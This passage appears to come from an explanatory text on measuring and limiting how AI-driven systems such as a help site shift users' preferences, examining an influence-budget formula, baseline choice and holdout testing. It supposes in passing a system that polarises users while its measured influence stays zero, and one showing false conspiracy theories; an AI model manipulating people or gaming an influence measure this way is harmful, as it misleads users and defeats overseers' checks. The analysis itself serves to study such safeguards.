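$B$ is the total budget for influence and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any time. Suppose the average article weight would fall to 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 over the next three months on the present help site, and to 1.1, 0.8 and 0.5 on a new version. The gaps between the two versions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so a budget of $B = 1$ would rule out the new version. The decline expected on the present site doesn't count toward the budget.

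$\delta_{\max}$ limits the size of the gap, not the speed of change as Kanwal and Tran say, so a gap just under the limit passes even if it opens overnight. The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a new version is equally likely to raise or lower a person's article weight by 1, the expected weight stays the same, and a site could polarise its users while its measured influence is zero.

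The biggest difficulty is choosing the baseline. If the help site closed, its users might go to a rival whose shorter texts would reduce their article weights to 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. Against that baseline, the new version has a total gap of only 0.3 and passes easily. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that a baseline without intervention is a poor choice when people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Helping a gambler quit would use up the budget, even though leaving the habit alone would use none of it.

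They add other conditions that could help in particular cases. One is that the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out showing Bob false conspiracy theories, whichever version of his preferences counts. It wouldn't settle Alice's case if the assistant had told her nothing false.

Any of these limits also requires a measure of preferences. Using an inferred reward is risky, because an error like the one from autoplay would look like influence on users. Kanwal and Tran mention a more practical measure, comparing how people act in one fixed situation. A help site could keep a random group on the baseline version and occasionally show everyone the same test page. If 50% of the baseline group open the article on that page and only 20% of the others do, the new version has changed how people choose. The company would still have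 to find out whether the new version changed what people want or what they know, and whether they are glad of the change.
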